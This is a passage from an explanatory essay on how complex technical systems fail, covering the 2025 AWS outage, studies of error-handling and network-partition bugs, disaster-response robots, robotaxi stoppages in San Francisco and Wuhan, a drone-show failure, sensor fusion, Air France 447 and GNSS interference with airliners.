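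Each part of the design was sensible by itself, as with the port drone's fly-home rule. Such loops can also run through things that designers rarely think of as connections, such as a machine's temperature. In another incident, an air-conditioning failure made a processor overheat. A temperature-control program put the machine to sleep, and a separate program that shares out work treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more. The extra work kept the machine overheating, and the cycle repeated.

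Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that, in their model, a metastable failure is impossible without a loop of this kind. A loop does not always cause a failure, because much depends on the order of events. They therefore redesigned the cluster manager to delay its sleep commands until the replacements were running. The delay must be longer than the time a server takes to wake plus the time the manager waits for a heartbeat, so if these are 60 and 10 seconds, it must exceed 70 seconds.

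They then proved that the new manager recovers from an adversary who crashes servers for a limited but unknown time. Once the attack has ended and the crashed servers are available again, the system returns to the required number of active servers, whatever state the attack left it in. The designer does not need to know that overload delays heartbeats. The new manager is more complicated than the old one, since it distinguishes five server states instead of two, yet its behaviour after such an attack is easier to predict.

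This is the kind of claim Alderson and Doyle asked for, because it specifies the system, the property and the disturbance. It applies only to that disturbance and to a simplified model of the system. Farahbakhsh and colleagues assume that messages about changes of state arrive reliably and that overload ends once enough servers are active. The proof therefore does not cover an opponent who forges heartbeats or never stops crashing servers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues expect new adversaries to expose new weaknesses, as happens in computer security.

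### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a rare bug at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, led to a metastable failure and then to problems with the safety mechanisms. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events in US Pacific time.

Many other AWS services rely on the DynamoDB database. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of names and network addresses. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly creates a new plan for which addresses to list. Three others, called Enactors, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that the work can continue if one fails.

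Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On 19 October, one Enactor made this check and then met unusually long delays. While it kept retrying, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them and began to delete old plans. As the deletion began, the slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, applied its own plan to DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the newer plan.

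The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now live, and every network address for that part of DynamoDB disappeared from the directory. The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped all three Enactors from applying further plans, so engineers had to make the repair by hand.

The addresses vanished at 11:48 p.m. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored all the records by 2:25 a.m. By then another problem had built up in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A manager program in EC2 holds a temporary lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew the leases, which had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

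AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It was a metastable failure, because repeated attempts kept the manager overloaded after the trigger had gone. AWS had no established recovery procedure. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the manager's computers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. EC2 virtual servers that customers had started before the outage kept running throughout.

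New virtual servers now started, but a backlog of network settings left many without working connections. Automatic health checks tested some of them too early and recorded failures, even though the equipment was healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, so the system repeatedly took equipment out of service and put it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover, which removed more capacity. Connection errors stopped after engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m.

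| Part of the system | Purpose | Role in the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent Enactors | Resilience | One overwrote another's newer plan |
| Check of a plan's age | Protection against old plans | Went out of date during the delay |
| Clean-up of old plans | Housekeeping | Deleted the live plan |
| Leases on physical servers | Keeping track of servers | Overloaded their manager when all needed renewal |
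| Health checks and failover | Resilience | Removed healthy capacity |

The main disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, until 2:20 p.m. The missing addresses account for the first 2 hours and 37 minutes, or 18 per cent of that time. The rest came after engineers had repaired the original fault.

A smaller failure that night shows how a fallback that handles missing responses can fail when a response is wrong. AWS's customer-support site moved to another region as designed. The site was built to bypass a system that holds account information if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate users.

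The outage is some of the best evidence for Perrow's theory outside accidents with machinery. Two Enactors interacted in a way nobody had planned, and the first failure caused others through links between services. Redundancy also made the original bug possible, since a single Enactor would have had no other to conflict with. However, a single Enactor could have left DynamoDB with outdated addresses whenever it failed. AWS doesn't report how often the other two kept the service going when one failed, so the outage alone can't show whether three were worse than one.

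The overload during recovery was easier to foresee than the bug. Huang and colleagues had already described four metastable failures that occurred at AWS between 2011 and 2021. After the 2025 outage, AWS said it would add tests of lease recovery and limit how much capacity health checks can remove at once. Both measures address a general kind of failure without requiring engineers to predict the exact sequence of events that might cause it.

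Microsoft's Exchange email service had an outage of almost 18 hours beginning on 12 November 2026. According to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), retries by users' programs delayed its recovery. In August, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had an outage of almost eight hours after traffic reached a new peak. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, quotes the company's explanation that a mechanism for adding capacity automatically had failed to react because it was set to monitor the main program but not a helper program that had reached its limit. In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, Hochstein lists reliability subsystems among the unavoidable sources of added complexity in such services.

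### What simple tests could have caught

Well-known outages may give a misleading picture of how complicated failures usually are. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) instead covers a random sample of 198 serious failures that users reported in five widely used programs for storing and processing data on many computers. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system.

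In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught about 28 of the 48 failures (58 per cent). Some of the mistakes were trivial, such as code that only recorded the error, or a note reading "TODO" in place of a response. One of these missing responses brought down a group of 4,000 machines. In other cases, the response was so wrong that running it once in a test would have revealed the problem.

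Error-handling code protects a system but has weaknesses of its own. This result does not show that it does more harm than good, because, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, their sample leaves out the many errors that programs handled correctly. Among the failures that were not catastrophic, only 25 per cent involved faulty error handling, which suggests that error handling often kept errors from spreading.

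Ninety per cent of the failures also needed no more than three events, such as starting a service or writing to a file, which is close to the pattern Kuhn and colleagues found. But the order of events mattered in 88 per cent of the failures that needed more than one. Three different events can happen in six orders, so testers may have to try six times as many cases as a count of combinations suggests. They rarely need a large system, since 98 per cent of the failures could occur on three machines or fewer.

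In *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018) studied 136 failures in 25 systems under one kind of degraded condition, the network partition, in which working computers lose contact with one another. The researchers took 88 of the failures from developers' records and 16 from published test reports, and found the other 32 with their own testing tool. About 80 per cent were catastrophic, here meaning that the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees, for example by losing data. In 21 per cent, the damage lasted after the network had recovered.

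A common mistake was to treat an unreachable computer as one that had stopped. A port that sends out a second drone whenever it loses contact with the first makes the same mistake, because the first may still be flying its route. In 29 per cent of the failures, the network partition was only partial, so some computers could reach a machine and others could not.

In one case, a MongoDB database had two copies, A and B, and a third machine, the arbiter, that helped choose a leader. A was the leader when it lost contact with B, though both could still reach the arbiter. B started an election and won, and the arbiter signalled A to step down. A then received no heartbeats from B, so it started another election and became leader again. The two kept replacing each other until the network recovered, and the database could not serve users during the elections.

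Isolating a single machine was enough to cause 88 per cent of the failures. Tests that deliberately cut network connections could reproduce 93 per cent, and three machines were enough to reproduce 83 per cent. To fix 47 per cent of the failures, developers had to redesign part of the system, which took an average of 205 days, compared with 81 days for ordinary coding mistakes.

Alquraan and colleagues left out low-priority reports and any failure that a simple crash could also have caused, so their sample does not show that 80 per cent of partitions, or even of failures during partitions, are catastrophic. Their figure is also not directly comparable with the 24 per cent of failures that Yuan and colleagues classed as catastrophic, because the two groups used different definitions.

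Both surveys suggest that complex systems do not fail mainly through combinations too obscure to find. Hindsight may make these failures look easier to test for than they were, but both groups also found problems they had not known about. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that searches for three simple mistakes in error-handling code. It found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice in nine systems, and developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these by publication. Alquraan and colleagues found 32 failures by testing just seven systems, using tests that averaged 30 lines of code.

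The surveys are less informative about overload. Yuan and colleagues drew their cases from databases of software bugs, and only 12 of the 198 were severe slowdowns. A retry storm can occur even when every program works as intended, so it may never appear in such a database. It may not appear in a test on three machines either, unless the testers also reproduce the load, the queue lengths and the delay before each retry.

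## Robots and driverless fleets in degraded conditions

A robot that stops in the road, on the stairs or among rubble may be in somebody's way, whereas users of a failed web server can go elsewhere. Mud, friction and traffic also affect robots, and these are harder to reproduce in a test than a queue of requests.

### Robots that failed every few hours

Early field robots failed often. In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Jennifer Carlson (2004) collected 44 failures from 13 studies of ground robots for urban combat and for search and rescue. On average, a robot ran for between 6 and 20 hours before it failed, depending on what counted as a failure. If failures come at a constant rate, a robot with an average of 6 hours has a 72 per cent chance of completing a two-hour search without a failure, and five such robots have only a 19 per cent chance of all completing it without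 one. With an average of 20 hours, the chances are 90 and 61 per cent.

Most physical failures were in the control system or in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or handle objects. Carlson also found that makers had designed and tested some bodies and effectors for only a narrow range of conditions, and that some radio links had too little range or capacity for use in cities. Much of this trouble came from using robots outside the conditions they were built for, rather than from obscure interactions between parts. In one of the studies, 94 per cent of failures stopped the robot's task until somebody repaired the robot.

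### The DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2015

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the finals of a contest for disaster-response robots in 2015. Each robot had an hour for a series of tasks that included driving a car, getting out of it, using a drill and climbing stairs. DARPA deliberately degraded the link between the robots and their remote operators, as a real disaster might.

*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, compiles the teams' own reports of what went wrong. All of the top six teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. No robot moved fast enough for speed alone to topple it, but operators in a hurry gave bad commands. Atkeson and colleagues, who had entered a robot themselves, believed before the contest that robots were the problem, but the contest convinced them that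 it was the operators. They also credited the operators with the robots' good performances, so removing the operators would not necessarily have helped.

The reports were voluntary, and every team had both a poor communications link and a time limit, so the reports can't show how many errors came from the link and how many from haste.

The robots were also sensitive to small changes. One team had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. Three teams had software bugs that they had missed in extensive testing, in simulation and on replicas of the course. Atkeson and colleagues doubted that more simulation would have made much difference.

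Their own robot was an Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics, which ran for hours or at most days between failures. They had planned to drill with both hands, which was more reliable than drilling with one as long as both arms worked. But the two forearms rarely worked at the same time. If each forearm works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other, a robot that needs both has them 64 per cent of the time, whereas a robot that can use either arm as a backup for the other has at least one working 96 per cent of the time.

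One safeguard did prevent several falls. The team's software estimated when the robot was about to push itself over and froze it, which gave the operator time to step in. Stopping was a good fallback for a single robot with a person watching it and nobody behind it.

### The San Francisco blackout

Driverless taxis now put far more robots in public places than any contest has. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, provides tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California. Like the Atlas robot, a Waymo car may stop and send a request for help to a person when its software has low confidence in what to do. The person advises the car but does not drive it, and the car usually then continues.

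On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns crossing. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

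Waymo (2026) set out the timing in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were out by noon, but for several hours the cars crossed dark junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests for confirmation rose well above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most areas. Waymo does not explain in the filing why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed.

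Waymo's earlier account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The cars could therefore do the task, but the people confirming it ran short of time.

Suppose remote staff can clear 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after 20 minutes 600 cars are waiting. A new request then waits ten minutes, although no car has a fault and every employee is working at full speed. If arrivals drop to 50 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only ten a minute and takes another hour to clear. If the cars had sent a third fewer requests from the start, no backlog would have formed.

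The order in which staff answer requests also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed pictures of Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars. Helping the second car in such a line achieves nothing until somebody has released the first. Smith speculated that poor sorting of requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. This resembles the feedback loops behind a metastable failure, but the blackout does not clearly qualify as one, because the traffic signals that triggered the trouble were still dark when Waymo withdrew its cars.

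Experts initially told Axios that the blackout had probably cut the mobile-phone links between the cars and the remote staff. Waymo instead blamed the volume of requests in its filing. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, had told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

### Counting the stops

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the blacked-out area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that, by the regulator's definition, the car could not end without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted at least 63 such retrievals in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing. It also reported more than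 1,500 stalled robotaxis there, but that figure matches the number of stops, not cars.

These figures allow a rough comparison with Carlson's robots of 2004. If all 829 cars had been in the area for the full 11 hours, they would have run for a total of 9,119 hours, or 5.7 hours per long stop and 145 hours per retrieval. The true averages are lower because many cars were there for only part of the time. If every long stop counts as a failure, the cars did no better in the blackout than the robots, whose lowest average was 6 hours. They may have done much better if only retrievals count, because few cars needed one.

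Waymo objects that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion and erratic human drivers. The objection is fair, and figures for a normal Saturday would show how much it matters. If the same cars usually make 1,200 long stops, the blackout had a modest effect, but if they usually make 50, it multiplied the number by more than thirty. Waymo released the blackout figures voluntarily but treats its regular reports of stops as confidential.

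The number of stops is also a poor guide to the harm, which depended on where the cars stopped. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its stopped cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it has per car, so nobody outside the company can replace the invented numbers in the queue with real ones.

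### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Several people had described this kind of failure before 20 December, though nobody could have predicted which junctions would jam. Smith and a colleague, Matthew Wansley, had called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote staff, lost communications and driverless cars blocking the road. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee recommended planning for emergencies. *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, published by Mexico Business News, recounts that San Francisco officials had documented dozens of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly in traffic before Waymo won approval for its commercial service in August 2023. The engineer Missy Cummings told Axios that the outage was not an edge case, because California loses power "all the time".

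Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was young, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. A check that takes an employee a few seconds is manageable with 50 cars, but the same rule produces a surge of requests with 20 times as many cars and a blackout across a third of the city. The problem came from the interaction between the rule and the size of the fleet, so tests on a single car would not have exposed it.

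Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for remote assistance. It can also mark a region as blacked out, after which cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager told the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This addresses the cause of the queue, but one wrong setting could affect every car in the region.

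### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began to receive calls at 8.57 p.m. A traffic police officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some did not dare to step out into heavy traffic, and local media said that a few were stuck for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

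The only official explanation is the police's first assessment, "system failure". One passenger said that customer service had mentioned a network fault. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that either a communication problem between the cars and Baidu's central computers or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop". 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, states as fact that the cars lost their connection and that other drivers ran into the back of some stopped cars, but names no source for either claim.

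A city transport official promised in April that the findings would become public. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the repairs. The connection theory is plausible because a shared link would explain why so many cars stopped on one evening. But a faulty software update or a bad instruction from the central computers would explain it equally well, and each cause would need a different repair.

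Chinese regulators responded more forcefully than American ones. In April they stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars, which kept companies from enlarging their fleets or entering new cities, and told local governments to review their own programmes. Baidu's service in Wuhan remained suspended. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) attributes these details to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The national review ended in late June, and regulators gradually resumed issuing licences, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By August passengers could again order Baidu cars in some outer districts of Wuhan, where traffic is lighter.

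On 30 July China approved its first compulsory safety standard for highly automated cars, which takes effect in July 2027. Work on it began in 2025, before the Wuhan stoppage, according to a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The standard requires a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, and sets rules for when and how the car may fall back on a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as stopping.

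The June draft's rule on lost connections bears most directly on Wuhan. According to 凤凰网, a car whose link is unstable, or whose remote helpers cannot respond, must find a reasonable course of action with its own equipment. A car that met this rule could still stop, but it would have to do so somewhere better than the middle of a ring road. An earlier draft also limited when remote staff may help with the driving, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026).

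In August, Chinese legislators began considering a road-safety bill that would make a car's manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations the car commits while driving itself (Xinhua, *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law*, 2026). *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reported in May that the United States had no federal law on the safety of driverless cars.

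### The Sydney drone show

Stopping is not an option for most aircraft. In May 2026 about a thousand drones were performing a light show above Sydney's Darling Harbour when many flew out of formation and almost 90 fell into the water. Nobody was hurt. Mejias and Roberts (2026) write in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* that the failure "has been blamed on radio interference". They cite no finished investigation, so it is not established where any interference came from or whether it was deliberate.

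The number of losses is evidence of a shared cause. If each drone independently had a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a show, an average show would lose one drone, and the chance of losing ten or more would be about one in nine million. Independent failures at anything near that rate can't explain the loss of almost 90 drones in one evening.

The other 900 or so drones may have stayed out of the water only because they were farther from the interference, in which case the drones that fell had no special weakness. But if all of them met the same interference, small differences in position, battery charge or timing decided which ones lost control, just as small differences decided the outcome near the tipping point of an overloaded database.

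Mejias and Roberts note that modern autonomous aircraft carry extra motors and backup flight computers so that no single fault brings one down. These backups do little against radio interference that reaches every aircraft's receivers at once, unless they can navigate without radio.

### A stop that is safe for one car but not for a hundred

In each of the three incidents, the machines depended on something they shared: in San Francisco a pool of remote staff, in Sydney apparently a stretch of the radio spectrum, and in Wuhan probably a link or program at Baidu. Safety figures for individual vehicles don't show this kind of dependence. For example, two fleets of 1,000 cars could have identical records for each car, with every car breaking down for one hour a year. If the breakdowns in the first fleet are independent, no car is stopped at a typical moment. The second fleet could still paralyse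 a city if all its cars break down in the same hour.

The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. On a one-way street with two lanes, other traffic can get past a single stopped car, but two side by side close the street. If the street is divided into 50 stretches, each with room for one stopped car per lane, and cars stop at random places, the chance that they close it somewhere is as follows:

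| Cars stopped on the street | Chance that the street is closed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 91% |

A designer who considers one car at a time would see only the table's first row and rightly conclude that stopping in the lane seldom blocks anyone. But as Koopman told Mexico Business News, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." Real fleets are likely to do worse than the table shows, because their cars do not stop at random. In a blackout they gather at dark junctions, where a single car can block two streets.

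Smith attributes part of the difficulty to the habit of treating each car as independent, both in its software and in its remote support. Part of his proposed remedy is for the industry's standard to set minimum requirements for a "minimal risk condition", the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue. A car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, might then no longer count as highly automated.

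Complexity in Perrow's sense explains only some of this. The San Francisco jam involved an unplanned interaction between a cautious rule and a large fleet. But when many vehicles share a link, losing it will affect them all, which is easy to foresee and has little to do with how complex each vehicle is. A fleet of very simple cars with the same link and stopping rule would have stopped too. In that respect, a more complex car that could find its own way to the kerb would have been easier to predict.

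An earthquake would be a harder test than any of these incidents because it could cut the power, the mobile network and some of the roads at once. After the blackout, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. Waymo's new blackout setting would help with dark traffic signals, but someone would still have to get the setting to the cars.

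### The crash record in ordinary conditions

Driverless fleets have also done a large amount of uneventful driving. Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and "a record of improving road safety". Baidu's financial report for the second quarter of 2026, quoted by FintecDaily, gives 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) without a human driver. Both distances come from the companies, and neither is accompanied by a number of crashes, so they don't provide a crash rate.

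Critics often list incidents without giving the distance driven, as Gioino does with Tesla robotaxis in Austin that hit trees, poles, buses and trucks within a single month, and Waymo cars that drove into crime scenes. A fleet that drives a hundred times as far will have more incidents even if each mile is much safer. To compare driverless cars with people, researchers need the number of incidents and the distance driven, along with a human benchmark for the same streets and the same kinds of crash.

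A driverless fleet's record over 100 million miles is better evidence about minor crashes than about deaths. By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, so even 100 million miles without a death would be weak evidence. Minor crashes are much more common, which makes a difference easier to detect. If human drivers had 300 injury crashes over the same distance (an invented figure) and driverless cars had 150, chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

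Despite the failures during the blackout, driverless cars could prevent many road deaths, even if a fleet jams a city once a year. Most road deaths happen in ordinary conditions, and these cars never drive drunk or look at a phone. Stopping also worked in part as a safety measure. In Wuhan the cars halted without injuring anyone, according to the police, and a car that kept going after losing track of its position might have done far worse.

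But crash rates leave out the main harm in San Francisco. A car stopped at a junction covers no miles and usually hits nothing, so a 40-minute delay to an ambulance does not affect the crash rate, and would not have done so even if the patient had died. California's count of stops lasting two minutes or more comes closer to measuring this harm, and would come closer still if regulators also recorded where each car stopped, for how long, and how many others stopped at the same time.

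## When sensors fail or are deceived

A driverless car that loses its link to remote staff can detect the loss and stop. But if its software places the car a metre to the left of its true position, the car may detect nothing wrong and will steer smoothly off course. Designers usually protect against missing and false readings by fitting several sensors and combining their data, a method called sensor fusion.

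### How software combines its readings

Fusion software gives each reading a weight proportional to one divided by its estimated variance, the average squared error, so that more reliable readings count for more.

Suppose the port drone now has map-matching software. The camera puts the drone on the fence line with a variance of 9, or a typical error of 3 metres. The satellite receiver puts it 6 metres to the east, also with a variance of 9. The two readings get equal weight, so the combined estimate is 3 metres east of the line. Its variance is 1/(1/9 + 1/9), or 4.5, so its typical error is 2.1 metres, compared with 3 metres for either sensor alone.

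Now suppose that the 6-metre reading comes from a counterfeit signal with a reported variance of 1. The reading gets 90 per cent of the weight, and the estimate moves to 5.4 metres east. If the drone is on the fence line, the estimate is nearly twice as wrong as before, yet its calculated typical error has fallen from 2.1 metres to 0.95. A similar problem occurs in airliners. According to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), newer flight computers look for the most accurate source of position, and a spoofed satellite receiver can report high integrity and be selected.

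Most fusion software also discards readings that disagree too much with its current estimate. In a common test, described by Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) in *Drift with Devil*, the software squares the disagreement, divides it by the sum of the two variances and usually rejects the reading if the result exceeds 3.84. The false reading scores 36/10, or 3.6, and passes. A reading 7 metres out would score 4.9 and fail. But if fog raises the camera's variance to 25, a false reading almost 10 metres out passes and gets 96 per cent of the weight. Poor conditions therefore make deception easier, even when the deceiver did not cause them.

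### Air France Flight 447

Some systems use the middle sensor reading instead of a weighted average. The Airbus A330 has three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Its computers use these measurements to calculate airspeed, and the flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If the readings are 275, 274 and 60 knots, they use 274, so one blocked probe does no harm. If ice blocks two probes, the middle reading is wrong. The designers allowed for this by making the computers switch to a control mode with fewer protections when the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in a second.

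On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked all three airspeed probes of an Air France A330 flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air-accident investigation authority, BEA, gives the sequence of events.

The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the aircraft cannot stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removes that protection and leaves only a stall warning.

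The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed until its wings could no longer hold it up. The other pilot had said "we've lost the speeds" within seconds, but neither connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Their screen showed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but no message that the speeds disagreed. All three displayed speeds were correct again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but by then the aircraft was stalling.

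The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The warning depends on sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft, and the computers discard their readings below 60 knots to prevent false alarms. When the pilot later correctly eased the nose down, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

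This is a good example of interactive complexity, because a sensible rule against false alarms made the warning sound in response to the correct action. The rule can't explain why the crew let the aircraft stall, since they had already failed to respond to nearly a minute of uninterrupted warning. BEA suggests several reasons why they didn't respond, including that the two co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected them, and that they may have mistaken the aircraft's shaking for a sign of flying too fast.

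The loss of data did not make the crash inevitable. BEA's simulation indicated that if the pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in height. BEA also studied 13 similar events on A330s and the related A340. In all 13, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Yet BEA found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed. In two cases, the crew switched the autopilot back on while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong.

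In these 13 events, crews commonly failed to follow the procedure, usually without serious consequences. The events can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because BEA chose them from those with enough data. The hazard was already known. Air France had begun replacing this type of probe two days before the accident, and the European regulator had reviewed earlier icing events without making the replacement compulsory. BEA criticised the safety case for assuming that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the fault. When the crew failed to steady the aircraft, diagnosing the fault became impossible, so the two human safeguards failed together.

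### Interference with airliners since 2022

Airliners can lose real measurements, as they did to the ice, and they now also receive false ones that people transmit deliberately. The transmissions are apparently not meant to harm airliners, since OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and controllers, found no case of a targeted attack on a civil aircraft. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* explains that states and armed groups mostly send counterfeit signals to misdirect military aircraft and drones, and that the signals spill over into civil airspace. Airliners there face degraded conditions rather than the adversarial ones that the drones face.

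The longest series of figures is in the *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. It reports that satellite-signal losses per 1,000 flights rose from 28.1 in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Participating airlines had about 1.5 million losses in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The data come from the aircraft, so they do not depend on pilots filing reports. But they count lost signals, so they may exclude some of the most misleading cases, in which a receiver still has a signal but it is counterfeit.

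Interference is much more common near conflicts. Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported that it affected nearly 123,000 flights over Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Sweden between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). In April, it affected more than 27 per cent of flights in the region. The countries traced the interference to Russian sites, including Kaliningrad and St Petersburg. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), ties much of Russia's jamming and spoofing to its war with Ukraine.

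The affected area has remained large since then. On 25 November 2026 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, listed 43 air-traffic regions affected during the previous week, from Helsinki to Yangon. It identifies likely jamming when several aircraft in an area report lower position quality, and spoofing when an aircraft's reported position jumps so far that the move would require an impossible speed.

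Estimates of how fast interference is growing differ. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, citing an IATA safety report, says interference rose 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025 across regions that include Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Signal losses in IATA's own flight data rose 43 per cent over the same period. Both figures could be right if interference grew fastest in the worst-affected regions or if spoofing grew faster than jamming, but the larger one does not apply to flying in general.

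In OPSGROUP's 2024 survey of 1,997 flight crew, about 70 per cent rated their concern about the effect of spoofing on safety as very high or extreme. The respondents were volunteers, and those who had experienced spoofing were probably more likely to answer. Regulators are calmer. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for EASA's online community, stresses that aircraft remain fully controllable and that flying is not becoming unsafe. Ken Munro, a security specialist quoted in The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025), agrees that spoofing will not bring down an aircraft by itself, but worries that it could start a cascade.

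### How one false position spreads

OPSGROUP counted at least 16 essential aircraft systems that use satellite navigation signals. Many use them for purposes other than navigation, so a false signal can affect more than the aircraft's ability to find its way.

| System | What it takes from the satellite receiver | Possible effect of a false signal |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft clock | Time and date | Jumps into the past or future |
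| Text messages to and from controllers | Time, through the clock | Ground computers reject messages as too old or from the future |
| Enhanced terrain warning | Position and altitude | False orders to "pull up", sometimes much later in the flight |
| Hybrid inertial unit | Corrections to its position | The main backup becomes wrong too |
| Navigation by ground beacons | Position, through the flight computer | The computer rejects genuine beacons as too far away |
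| Position broadcast | Position | Controllers and other aircraft receive the wrong location |

A pilot who loses satellite navigation would not expect to lose text messaging with controllers as well, but both depend on the same clock. Once the flight computer has adopted a false position, an outlier test can flag a correct beacon reading as faulty.

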